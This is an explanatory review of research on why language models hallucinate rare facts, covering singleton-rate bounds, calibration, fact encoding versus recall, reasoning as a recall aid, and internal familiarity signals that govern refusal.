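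The judge can also reject true statements. If the true statements it rejects make up 10% of the test, they make up 20% of the source text. In a model with δ = 0, statements below the threshold then make up 20% of the output. Each true statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the output. This is very small, so nearly all of the 20% must be false.

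For a birthday that the training text never states, the judge can do no better than chance. It gets all the true items wrong if it rejects every date and all the false ones wrong if it accepts every date, and any rule in between also averages 50% errors because any of the dates could be the right one. If missing birthdays make up 20% of the source, the judge gets at least about 10% of the whole test wrong, and doubling that gives the 20% in the theorem.

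The same inequality applies to errors with other causes. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". If it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" for each, it will be wrong at least half the time, averaged over the two prompts, however much text it was trained on.

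### Why pretraining keeps δ small

δ is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the source text made up of responses to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. If those responses make up 90% of the output but 80% of the source text, δ is 0.1, and the model is too confident in them.

A model like this could easily reduce its loss by multiplying the probabilities of those responses by 0.44 and rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. This would bring the responses' share down to 80% and lower the loss by about 0.044 nats per statement. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the loss with respect to this multiplier at 1. If training has reached a point where no small adjustment lowers the loss, the slope is zero and so is δ.

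The argument is about the loss on fresh text from the same source. A model that trains on the same text many times can become overconfident about what it has memorised, and its δ can then grow even as its training loss falls.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that real base models are well calibrated on the meaning of their answers. They asked each model each question many times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. On four sets of questions, base models with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters were correct about as often as their confidence implied when they answered in a word or a sentence, but they were not reliably calibrated when they reasoned step by step first. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a model can correct its confidence during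 training only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. This kind of calibration differs from a small δ, but the explanation is similar because in both cases training removes easy improvements.

Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any answer style. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of this miscalibration to the chat format, because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it. The bound still holds for these models, but a large δ can make it too weak to be useful.

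### Escaping the bound

A model that always replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. This does not contradict the theorem, because such a model is badly miscalibrated. If 99% of questions in the training text are followed by an answer and 1% by "I don't know", the model gives that reply 100% of the time instead of 1%, so δ is 0.99 and the bound falls far below zero.

A model that only recites its training text also avoids errors, as long as the text is true. If 20% of the source is missing from the training sample, statements in the sample make up 80% of the source but all of the model's output. That makes δ about 0.2, enough to cancel a singleton rate of 20%. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful example, a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and abstains on all others. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Post-training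 could in principle teach an assistant to abstain whenever it lacks the answer, although benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining discourage this.

Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, since an overconfident model that invents birthdays as often as a calibrated one is no safer. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model almost certainly hallucinates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Most of those statements are false, and concentrating the probability on a few does not help because the model has no way to pick the true ones. If at most one in a million unseen statements is true, then with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false.

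Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated texts that judges rejected closely tracked the share that were new. But the judges decided only whether each text could be a review, so the test measured coherence more than truth.

### Varying the singleton rate in practice

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They started with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. The facts were film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 records and then generated another 10,000. Any generated record that did not match a real one counted as a hallucination.

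The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly, from about 0 to about 50%, as the singleton share increased from 0 to 100%. The rate was lower than the singleton share, which is consistent with the theory because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns did not treat the bound as an exact formula because the size of each effect varied with the model and the data.

They then deliberately miscalibrated some models by repeating part of the training data. Repeating 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved hallucination in some cases. The effect was greatest when many facts appeared only once. It disappeared when they repeated every example, because this leaves the relative frequencies unchanged. They attribute the reduction to overconfidence about some facts, which makes a model generate those facts more often and produce fewer uncertain statements.

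An experiment tested whether this works in neural networks by fine-tuning four older language models on 10,000 invented biographies, repeating some biographies either early or late in training. The table shows the effect on the hallucination rate.

| Model | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | little or no change | lower |
| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | 8–10% lower | higher |

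The largest reduction the researchers highlight, about 40%, came from T5-Small with a singleton rate of 28%, when they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training. T5 has a separate component for reading its input. Most current chatbots share GPT-2's simpler design, so the smaller GPT-2 figure is probably a better guide to them. Combining early and late repetition did not help any of the models.

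These hallucination rates come from text that the models wrote freely. A model can lower such a rate by writing about people whose facts it has learned well, but when a user asks a question, the user sets the subject. Miao and Kearns separately measured how well models recalled facts when prompted. In T5-Small, the error rate on prompts dipped slightly after the repetition began and then levelled off, while without repetition it kept falling. The repetition therefore reduced falsehoods in free-form text but prevented some further learning. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

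The fine-tuning results can't fully separate the effect of missing facts from that of poorly learned ones. The training sets were all the same size, so in those with more singletons, the model also saw each fact fewer times on average. Some of the extra hallucination may have come from facts the model had seen but not learned.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Kalai and Vempala assume, mostly for convenience, that each document contains at most one fact. They say the result extends to documents with several facts. The assumption that the training text contains no falsehoods makes the result stronger, because a model that learns from false text should make more errors. In the 2025 theorem, Kalai and colleagues assume that each fact can be written in only one way. They expect more hallucinations when there are several ways.

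The assumption that mentions are independent matters more. Suppose a newspaper prints an obituary with someone's birthday, and 30 websites copy it. The birthday appears 31 times in the corpus, so it is not a singleton, although every mention comes from one source. If websites copied every obituary like this, the singleton rate could be close to zero while most people's birthdays were missing from the corpus. Removing the copies would raise the singleton rate without changing which facts the corpus contains. A measured singleton rate therefore depends on how thoroughly the developers have removed duplicates.

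The theory also assumes that a model cannot infer one fact from another, but real facts often come with clues. Kalai and Vempala note, for example, that a model might hallucinate less about people who eat the same lunch every day. If 20% of facts of a certain kind are missing from the training data but clues let the model guess half of them correctly, its hallucination rate can be 10% instead of 20%. Their more general theorem allows for mild clues by letting the most likely unseen statement be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. This multiplies one of the error terms by r, so strong clues make the bound useless.

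Finally, users may not ask about people in proportion to how often the corpus mentions them. Suppose the people whose birthdays are missing from the corpus account for 20% of mentions but 90% of the population. A calibrated base model that remembers everything else would get about 20% of questions wrong if the questions followed the corpus frequencies, but about 90% wrong if they were about people picked at random. The minimum rate therefore doesn't predict how often a particular user will see a false answer.

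### Singletons and scientific discovery

Deleting singletons from the training text would bring the measured singleton rate to zero, but this would not show that the model would hallucinate less. The Good–Turing estimate would no longer apply, because the remaining text would not be a random sample of the source. The model might write about obscure people less often, but it would have even less information to draw on when a user asked about one.

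Deleting rare data could also make models worse at finding new truths. A correct scientific prediction, like a hallucination, is a statement outside the training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore replaced the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In their theory, a limited set of candidate statements, which they call the frontier, each have a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. The rest are almost all false. The expected number of discoveries per hallucination on the frontier is then between

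$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

If every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model makes one discovery for each hallucination. If the chance is 10%, it makes one discovery for every nine hallucinations. For a calibrated model, the probability of making a discovery also has upper and lower limits that rise with the singleton rate.

They tested this by fine-tuning two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on datasets with singleton rates from 0 to 100%. In one task, the models had to name an exact material given a set of chemical elements, some target properties and the geometry of a crystal with its atoms unlabelled. The training materials came from a November 2024 version of a public database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the test materials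 after training without singletons and 27.8% after training only on singletons. In a second task, the models had to find a single change to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. Their success rate again rose with the singleton rate.

The effect of singletons on hallucination depended on the test. On unseen materials from the 2024 database, more singletons led to more discoveries and more hallucinations, as the theory predicts. On the newer materials, almost everything the model proposed was new, regardless of its training data. More singletons there increased the share of proposals that were correct, so hallucinations fell.

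When gpt-oss-20b was trained on the second-stage data three or five times, discoveries no longer rose with the singleton rate. Calibration error increased with the singleton rate, which it had not done after a single pass. However, extra passes helped when the singleton rate was low.

For materials, a singleton in these experiments is a combination of elements that occurs only once in the training set, such as iron and oxygen, rather than a single fact. A set with more singletons usually covers more combinations, and this variety could itself explain the gains. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore repeated the materials test with 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 combinations, and discoveries still rose with the singleton rate. However, when both numbers are fixed, raising the singleton rate leaves more examples for each of the other combinations. With no singletons, each combination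 has two examples. At a singleton rate of 40%, 4,000 combinations have one example each and the other 1,000 have six. The gain could therefore come partly from training on more examples of some combinations.

The benefit also depends on patterns that carry over between cases. A model can learn something about chemistry from a material it has seen once and use it to make predictions about another. One person's birthday gives no information about anyone else's, so these results do not show that birthdays that appear only once in the training text would help a model in the same way.

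## Tests of current models: rare facts missing, or stored but not recalled

The singleton theory concerns facts that the training text never states. When the text does state a fact, even rarely, a wrong answer may come from a failure to store the fact or a failure to recall it. Two 2026 studies of finished models differ on which matters more. Results from Smith and colleagues suggest that many rare facts are missing or only weakly stored. Results from Calderon and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have stored most of the rarer facts too, but can't always recall them.

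### References on common and obscure topics

Smith and colleagues asked models to list ten scholarly references from memory on each of 24 topics, which ranged from broad to narrow. One group of topics narrows from health to infectious disease, then malaria prevention, then insecticide-treated bed nets. The prompt allowed only a list, so the models almost never declined. The 38 models, three of which ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, produced 8,913 references.

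SourceVerify, an automated service, looked up each reference in scholarly databases and scored how well its title, authors, year, journal and identifier matched the real record. A matching detail raises the score, a contradicted one lowers it, and a missing one doesn't affect it. A reference with the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year and no identifier scores 0.6. Another language model judged whether each reference was relevant to the topic. Quality is the SourceVerify score multiplied by the relevance score, so it runs from 0 to 1.

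To estimate how common each topic is in training text, Smith and colleagues counted the works about it in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. The counts run from 32 for school dropout prevention in rural areas to 8.6 million for energy. They then fitted a formula to 16 dense models (models that use all their parameters for every token) with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

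$$\text{quality}=\sigma\left(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

S is the number of works on the topic. P is the parameter count, and the coefficients make sense only if P is in billions. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For the four health topics, the formula gives:

| Topic | Works | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
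|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 8.5 million | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Infectious disease | 469,000 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Malaria prevention | 13,500 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | 1,330 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.53 |

A model with 70 billion parameters reaches a quality of 0.5 on topics with about 220,000 works, and a model with 405 billion parameters reaches it on topics with about 780. The coefficient for size is more than three times the coefficient for works, so a tenfold increase in model size offsets a more than 1,600-fold drop in the number of works.

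The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality, and size alone explains 42%. Training accounts for some of the rest. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are the same size, but Llama scored 0.32 and Qwen scored 0.05. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45, well below the older Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 0.61.

The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and SourceVerify could confirm 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Larger models more often named a real paper but got some of its details wrong. Llama 3.1 405B got 72% of its references fully right.

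### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues explain the formula with an idea from research on how neural networks represent concepts. At each step, a network represents its input as a list of N numbers, or a direction in N dimensions. It has to represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. If concept i has direction v_i, the result of looking it up is

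$$r_i=\langle v_i,v_i\rangle+\sum_{j\neq i}\langle v_i,v_j\rangle$$

The angle brackets measure how far two directions overlap. The first term is the signal from the concept itself, and the sum is interference from all the others. Two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N. If the signal grows with the concept's frequency f in the training text as f^b, the model can recall the concept when

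$$f^{\,b}>\frac{1}{\sqrt N}$$

The signal gets stronger with more mentions, and interference gets weaker as the model has more dimensions. If b is 1, a model with four times as many dimensions can recall concepts that are half as common. The logarithm of the ratio of signal to interference is the sum of one term for frequency and one for size, which matches the form of the fitted formula.

The match is weak evidence for the account, because many other mechanisms would also make recall rise with both quantities. Smith and colleagues present the account as a motivation for the formula, not a derivation of it. They could not measure the signal, the number of usable dimensions or the frequency of any single fact, so their fit shows only the combined effect. The condition above also simplifies the interference, which depends on the number and strength of active competing concepts. A single very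 common competitor could interfere more than the average overlap suggests.

### Does the number of works measure exposure?

When a topic has more works, a model has more papers to learn about, but each paper does not necessarily appear more often in the training data. The models also chose which ten references to list. A model asked about health can list ten of the most famous papers in medicine. It has few to choose from when the topic is school dropout prevention in rural areas, for which the database search found only 32 works, and it loses points for naming a real paper on a neighbouring subject. The effect of topic frequency may therefore come partly from the number of well-known papers on each topic.

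DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested at 1.6 trillion parameters, had the highest overall quality (0.85). It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on the rarest topic. But across all 24 topics, its quality had almost no correlation with the number of works per topic (0.02), so those two scores exaggerate the trend for this model.

Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarest topic. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and rounding explains little of the difference. The estimate is also sensitive to the coefficient for size. Changing it by one standard error in either direction, with the others fixed, gives 18 trillion or 66 trillion.

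Citation counts are a closer measure of exposure, because each citation usually repeats a paper's details. If frequency determines recall, small models should recall only the most cited papers, and larger models should also recall less cited ones. Smith and colleagues found this pattern among the real papers that the models named. The median citation count was 2,419 for papers named by Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for those named by Llama 3.1 405B.

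*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) found a similar link within a single model. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen were completely right, 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 did not exist. For the real papers, how closely GPT-4.1's version matched the true record rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. Above about 1,200 citations, GPT-4.1 reproduced the records almost word for word.

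GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right for papers with the fewest citations, but journals and page numbers only for papers with many more. It was unreliable on years at every citation count. A full citation normally includes all of these details, so each should appear in the training data about equally often. Frequency alone therefore doesn't seem to determine what a model recalls about a paper.

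These results do not show that frequency causes better recall, because the researchers studied finished models and could not vary the training text. Smith also co-founded SourceVerify, which gives him an interest in the results. His four co-authors checked the service's accuracy and found that it agreed with human raters 94% of the time. It never accepted an invented reference, but it failed to confirm some real papers whose details the model had garbled. If that happens more often on obscure topics, the effect of frequency would look slightly larger than it is.

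### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Smith and colleagues' test can't show whether a model that invents a reference has stored the real ones. Calderon and colleagues designed their test to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but doesn't recall. One of their facts concerns the Scottish band Love and Money. To test encoding, they gave the model the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, which names three of the founders, and cut it off after "along with bassist". The model had to complete the sentence with the name Bobby Paterson, or give the name in answer to a question placed after the same passage. To test knowledge, they removed the passage and asked for the bassist in two wordings and for the band in two others.

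Gemini 2.5 Pro selected facts from Wikipedia and wrote the questions, and facts with ambiguous questions were dropped. Each of 13 models then answered every question eight times without reasoning and eight times with it. The table gives results for six of the models as shares of all facts. The last column is calculated from the first two columns of figures.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled directly, as a share of encoded facts |
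|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 6% |

Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points.

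Multiplying these figures shows that Gemini 3 Pro both encoded and directly recalled about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, the 60% would have risen only to 63%. By this measure, most of its trouble with rare facts comes from recall. The other frontier models showed the same pattern. The smaller Gemma models had a much larger gap between popular and rare facts in encoding, so they often lacked the rare facts altogether.

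### One success against four

Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions, which require one success out of two for encoding but four out of four for knowledge. A hypothetical model that passed each of the six tests for 90% of facts, independently of the others, would pass at least one encoding test for 99% of facts and all four knowledge questions for 66%. These figures are close to GPT-5's, although the hypothetical model would do equally well with and without the passage.

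The same rule can magnify the difference between popular and rare facts. If a model passes each test for 95% of popular facts and 85% of rare ones, the gap is 2 points for encoding and 29 points for knowledge. A single difference in how reliably the model answers can therefore produce both a small encoding gap and a large recall gap.

A model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail the others, so the real effect of the rule should be smaller than in this example. But the results by direction show that the rule still matters. GPT-5 answered both questions in the original direction for 83% of the facts it had encoded, both reversed questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. It therefore failed in both directions for only about 8% (100 − 83 − 74 + 65). Most of the facts that count as unrecalled were ones that GPT-5 could produce in one direction but not the other.

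The passage may also help a model guess. It is about 100 words long and narrows down the possible answers, so a correct completion doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, but the model that selected the facts may have misjudged some. Testing models on facts newer than their training text would show how often they can guess the answer from the passage alone.

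Other results support the claim that models store facts they can't recall. When Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. The models could evidently recognise many answers they couldn't produce. Frontier models also still encoded nearly all the facts when the threshold for success rose from half of attempts to virtually all. The recall problem therefore seems real, but the share of facts that a frontier model can't produce at all is well below the headline figure of a quarter to a third.

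### Recall through reasoning

Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest, even though facts like the name of a bassist leave little to reason about. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of rare encoded facts by 20 points and of popular ones by 11, narrowing the gap from 21 points to about 12.5.

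In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but not directly recalled, and at most about 20% of those they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning mainly helps a model reach what it has stored. Their totals are somewhat high because they count a fact as known if the model succeeds either with or without reasoning, and don't subtract the facts it knows only without reasoning.

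Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps. They used models whose reasoning can be turned on or off, so the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. Each model answered 2,000 closed-book questions up to 100 times, and the researchers measured the share of questions it got right at least once. Reasoning raised this share for all three models, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, especially on questions about years, but reasoning also improved the accuracy of single answers.

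Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The accuracy of single answers still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Real reasoning reached 27.9% and 56.9%, so the filler alone produced most of the gain for single answers. A single "Let me think." helped less. On one question set, results got worse once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

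The content of the reasoning also matters. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and correctly arrived at Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the related facts from its reasoning, removed the one that gave the answer, and supplied the rest in a new prompt with reasoning turned off. The model again answered correctly, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Related facts also helped more than filler when the researchers repeated the procedure over both question sets. They call this factual priming, by analogy with human memory, where thinking of one thing can bring related things to mind.

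Priming can also spread errors. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On the first question set, 41% of answers were right when all the checked facts were true, and 26% when at least one was false. On the second, the figures were 71% and 32%. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains part of the difference, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question. Even this doesn't show that the false facts caused the wrong answers, since shaky recall could produce both. Obscure subjects may be especially prone to this problem, because the facts related to them tend to be obscure too.

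The gains from reasoning depend on the model and the task. In Smith and colleagues' test, reasoning lowered the quality of references from 0.23 to 0.17 for Qwen3 14B and from 0.29 to 0.21 for Qwen3 32B, although it helped the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Gekhman and colleagues found large gains for Qwen3 32B, but they allowed many attempts at short questions instead of one attempt at a list. Similarly, Calderon and colleagues found that when a prompt told Gemma models to reason, the models, which had no special training in reasoning, were more likely to find the right answer at least once but less likely to give it consistently.

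Models may also use reasoning poorly when recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models recall more when a prompt tells them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. Reinforcement learning on factual questions improved their recall further. These gains would be hard to explain if the models had not stored the facts.

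### Learning a fact and learning to recall it

A controlled experiment gives more direct evidence that a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned copies of Pythia-410M on the capitals of invented countries. They first trained one copy on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B," and another on the same facts in five forms, including questions and dialogue. They then gave both copies identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. The table shows how often each copy then correctly completed different prompts about the new facts.

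| Prompt | First stage with statements only | First stage with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies had learned the new facts equally well by the first measure, but only one could produce them after a colon, so it must have learned how to do this before it saw the facts. The first stage helped even when it paired every country with the wrong capital, and it helped almost as much when its facts were about currencies. Four times as much training on the new facts in the same form left the first copy at 0% on the list prompt. A developer who saw only that score might wrongly conclude that the model needed more exposures.

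To confirm that the facts were there, Jang and colleagues replaced the model's internal state just before the answer to the failing list prompt with the one produced by the statement. Accuracy on the list prompt rose from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap cut accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. A state taken from a question about a different country worked almost as well, so the swapped state can't have carried the answer.

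Jang and colleagues gave every fact the same amount of training, so they did not test whether rare facts are harder to recall. In their experiment, the model learned a form from other facts and applied it to new ones, much as models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments learned from the biographies of celebrities. A rare fact therefore does not need to appear in every form itself, so appearing in few wordings does not necessarily make it harder to recall.

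The barrier is also likely to be lower in current assistants, which have been trained on many kinds of questions. The largest models in the experiment had about 1.5 billion parameters, and one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already completed 60% of the list prompts after training on statements alone. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that copied Wikipedia's wording and more natural ones in any of 13 models. Wording therefore probably doesn't explain why frontier models recall rare facts less well, although the direction of the question still matters.

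### Different parts of the tail

The two main studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they test different facts. Calderon and colleagues took theirs from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia for training text, and many websites copy it, so even a fact from a rarely viewed page may appear many times in the training data. Mozafari and colleagues also found that page views are a poor guide to frequency among obscure entities. By contrast, a little-cited paper's authors and page numbers may appear in only a handful of documents.

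*Blind Men and the Elephant* tests rarer facts, using long-tail facts from text that training-data filters had removed, so a model may have had few or no chances to learn them. The best open-weight model tested gave every documented account for only about half of the facts. A model that has encoded 98% of a set of Wikipedia facts could have encoded a far smaller share of these.

The studies also differ in how many cues they give the models. A 100-word passage about a band contains many more cues to its bassist's name than a research topic's name gives to any particular paper. A model that can't list a paper on rural school dropout might still complete its title in a sentence that cites it. Researchers could test this by running Calderon and colleagues' encoding test on the kind of references that Smith and colleagues used. If models completed most of the references they had failed to list,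 recall would be the main problem there too.

The idea of signal and interference could fit both sets of results. Training might leave a rare fact with a signal too weak to stand out when the model sees only a short question, but strong enough when a passage or a chain of reasoning adds related cues. "Missing" and "stored but not recalled" would then describe different strengths of the same kind of signal. None of the studies has measured that strength directly, so this remains a hypothesis.

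So far, the evidence that recall is the main obstacle applies only to frontier models and to facts of the kind found in Wikipedia. Smaller models lack many of even those facts. Gemma 3 4B, for example, had failed to encode 57% of them. *KGHaluBench* found a similar shift with size. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters often seemed not to recognise the entity in a question, and on average 55% of their responses had little to do with it, compared with 12% for large commercial models. Errors in specific details fell much less. The paper attributes the remaining errors to a lack of deeper knowledge, but its test could not distinguish details the models lacked from details they had stored but did not recall.

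### Do larger models make fewer errors?

Smith and colleagues' formula and the Gemma results both favour larger models. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models were better at both storing and recalling facts. The 27-billion-parameter model had encoded five times as many facts as the 1-billion-parameter model, and direct recall of encoded facts rose from 6% to 47%. Size may not be the only reason, because larger models often differ in their training as well. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that size increases what a model stores without necessarily improving recall. They cite recall failures as a share of all facts, which rose from 13% in the smaller model to 32% in the larger one, even with reasoning. But a model can fail to recall a fact only if it has encoded it, so this share can rise even when the model recalls more of what it has encoded.

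The overshadowing law of Zhang and colleagues predicts that larger models will more often give a common answer to a rare question, but size had only a slight effect within the Pythia family. Smith and colleagues' results show something like overshadowing in finished models, but in the smallest Llama model, which kept returning to *Polyarchy*, while the largest drew most on less-cited literature. Similar facts can still interfere with each other in larger models. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 could confuse even highly cited papers when their titles and authors overlapped.

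A larger model can also know more without becoming more likely to abstain when it doesn't know. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. That rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. Suppose a small model recalls 100 of 1,000 rare facts and gives false answers about 810 of the other 900, while a large one recalls 500 and gives false answers about 450 of the other 500. Both have a hallucination rate of 90%, although the large model makes 360 fewer false statements. Overshadowing, in which a model gives a common answer to a rare question, could still increase, for example from 80 of the small model's errors to 120 of the large model's. Better recall means that a model has to guess or abstain less often, but it does not determine which the model does.

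## Why a model answers when it does not know

A model that can't recall a rare fact can still decline to answer, and models differ widely in how often they do. In Sun and colleagues' test, GPT-4 declined far more often when asked about rare subjects than about common ones, while Llama 2 declined about equally often for both.

### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

Some of the evidence on this choice comes from the models' internals. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

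They then used a sparse autoencoder to break down the model's internal state at the last token of each name. This small, separate network rewrites the state as a sum of a few "features" chosen from thousands. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing. For each feature and entity type, they took the share of known names that activated the feature and subtracted the share of unknown names that did. To find general signals, they ranked the features by their lowest score across the four entity types, so a feature that responded only to films would rank low.

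One feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while another responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". In a check with 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the features for unknown names responded more often and the features for known names responded less often.

To see whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the model's internal state x by hand:

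$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Here d is the feature's direction and α sets how strongly to add it. Given 100 questions about unknown entities of each type, the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model declined some. With the unknown-name feature added, it declined almost all of them, and also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. When asked about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, the model normally declined, but with the known-name feature added it made up an answer. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer.

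These interventions were strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the internal state it was added to, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Still, the researchers found the features in the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions, and the same features changed how often the chat model declined. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a signal of whether a name is familiar, which post-training seems to connect to refusal.

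The signal also affects recall. Some of the model's attention heads (components that copy information from earlier tokens) fetch a subject's attributes from its name. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names. A model that treats an obscure name as unfamiliar might therefore fail to produce a fact it has stored. This could contribute to the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues measured, but nobody has tested this connection.

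### How a familiar name leads to a made-up fact

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names switch them off. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the familiarity features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

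The mechanism can also fail without any tampering. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal.

Uneven fact frequencies can lead a model to guess instead of refusing. Suppose a corpus mentions an invented novelist, Orla Venn, in 3,000 documents, mostly reviews and festival programmes, but only two of them give her birthplace. The 3,000 mentions are enough for the model to recognise her name, but two are too few for it to learn where she was born. When a user asks for her birthplace, her name activates the familiarity features, which suppress the refusal. The attention heads then retrieve only loose associations, such as the language she writes in and the town that hosts the festival, and these make some towns more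 probable than others. The model has to write something next, so it names one of those towns as fluently as it would state a fact it had learned.

The trouble is that familiarity belongs to the name, while the question is about one particular fact. The two can come apart in either direction:

| | The model can recall the fact | The model can't recall the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | right answer | made-up answer |
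| Unfamiliar name | may decline a question it could answer | declines |

If this account is right, a model that has learned to decline should make up the most facts about moderately well-known subjects, and fewer about very obscure ones. GPT-4's results in Sun and colleagues' test loosely fit this prediction, since it gave fewer false answers about obscure subjects than about popular ones. Llama 2 gave more false answers about obscure subjects, perhaps because its refusals depended less on how familiar the subject was.

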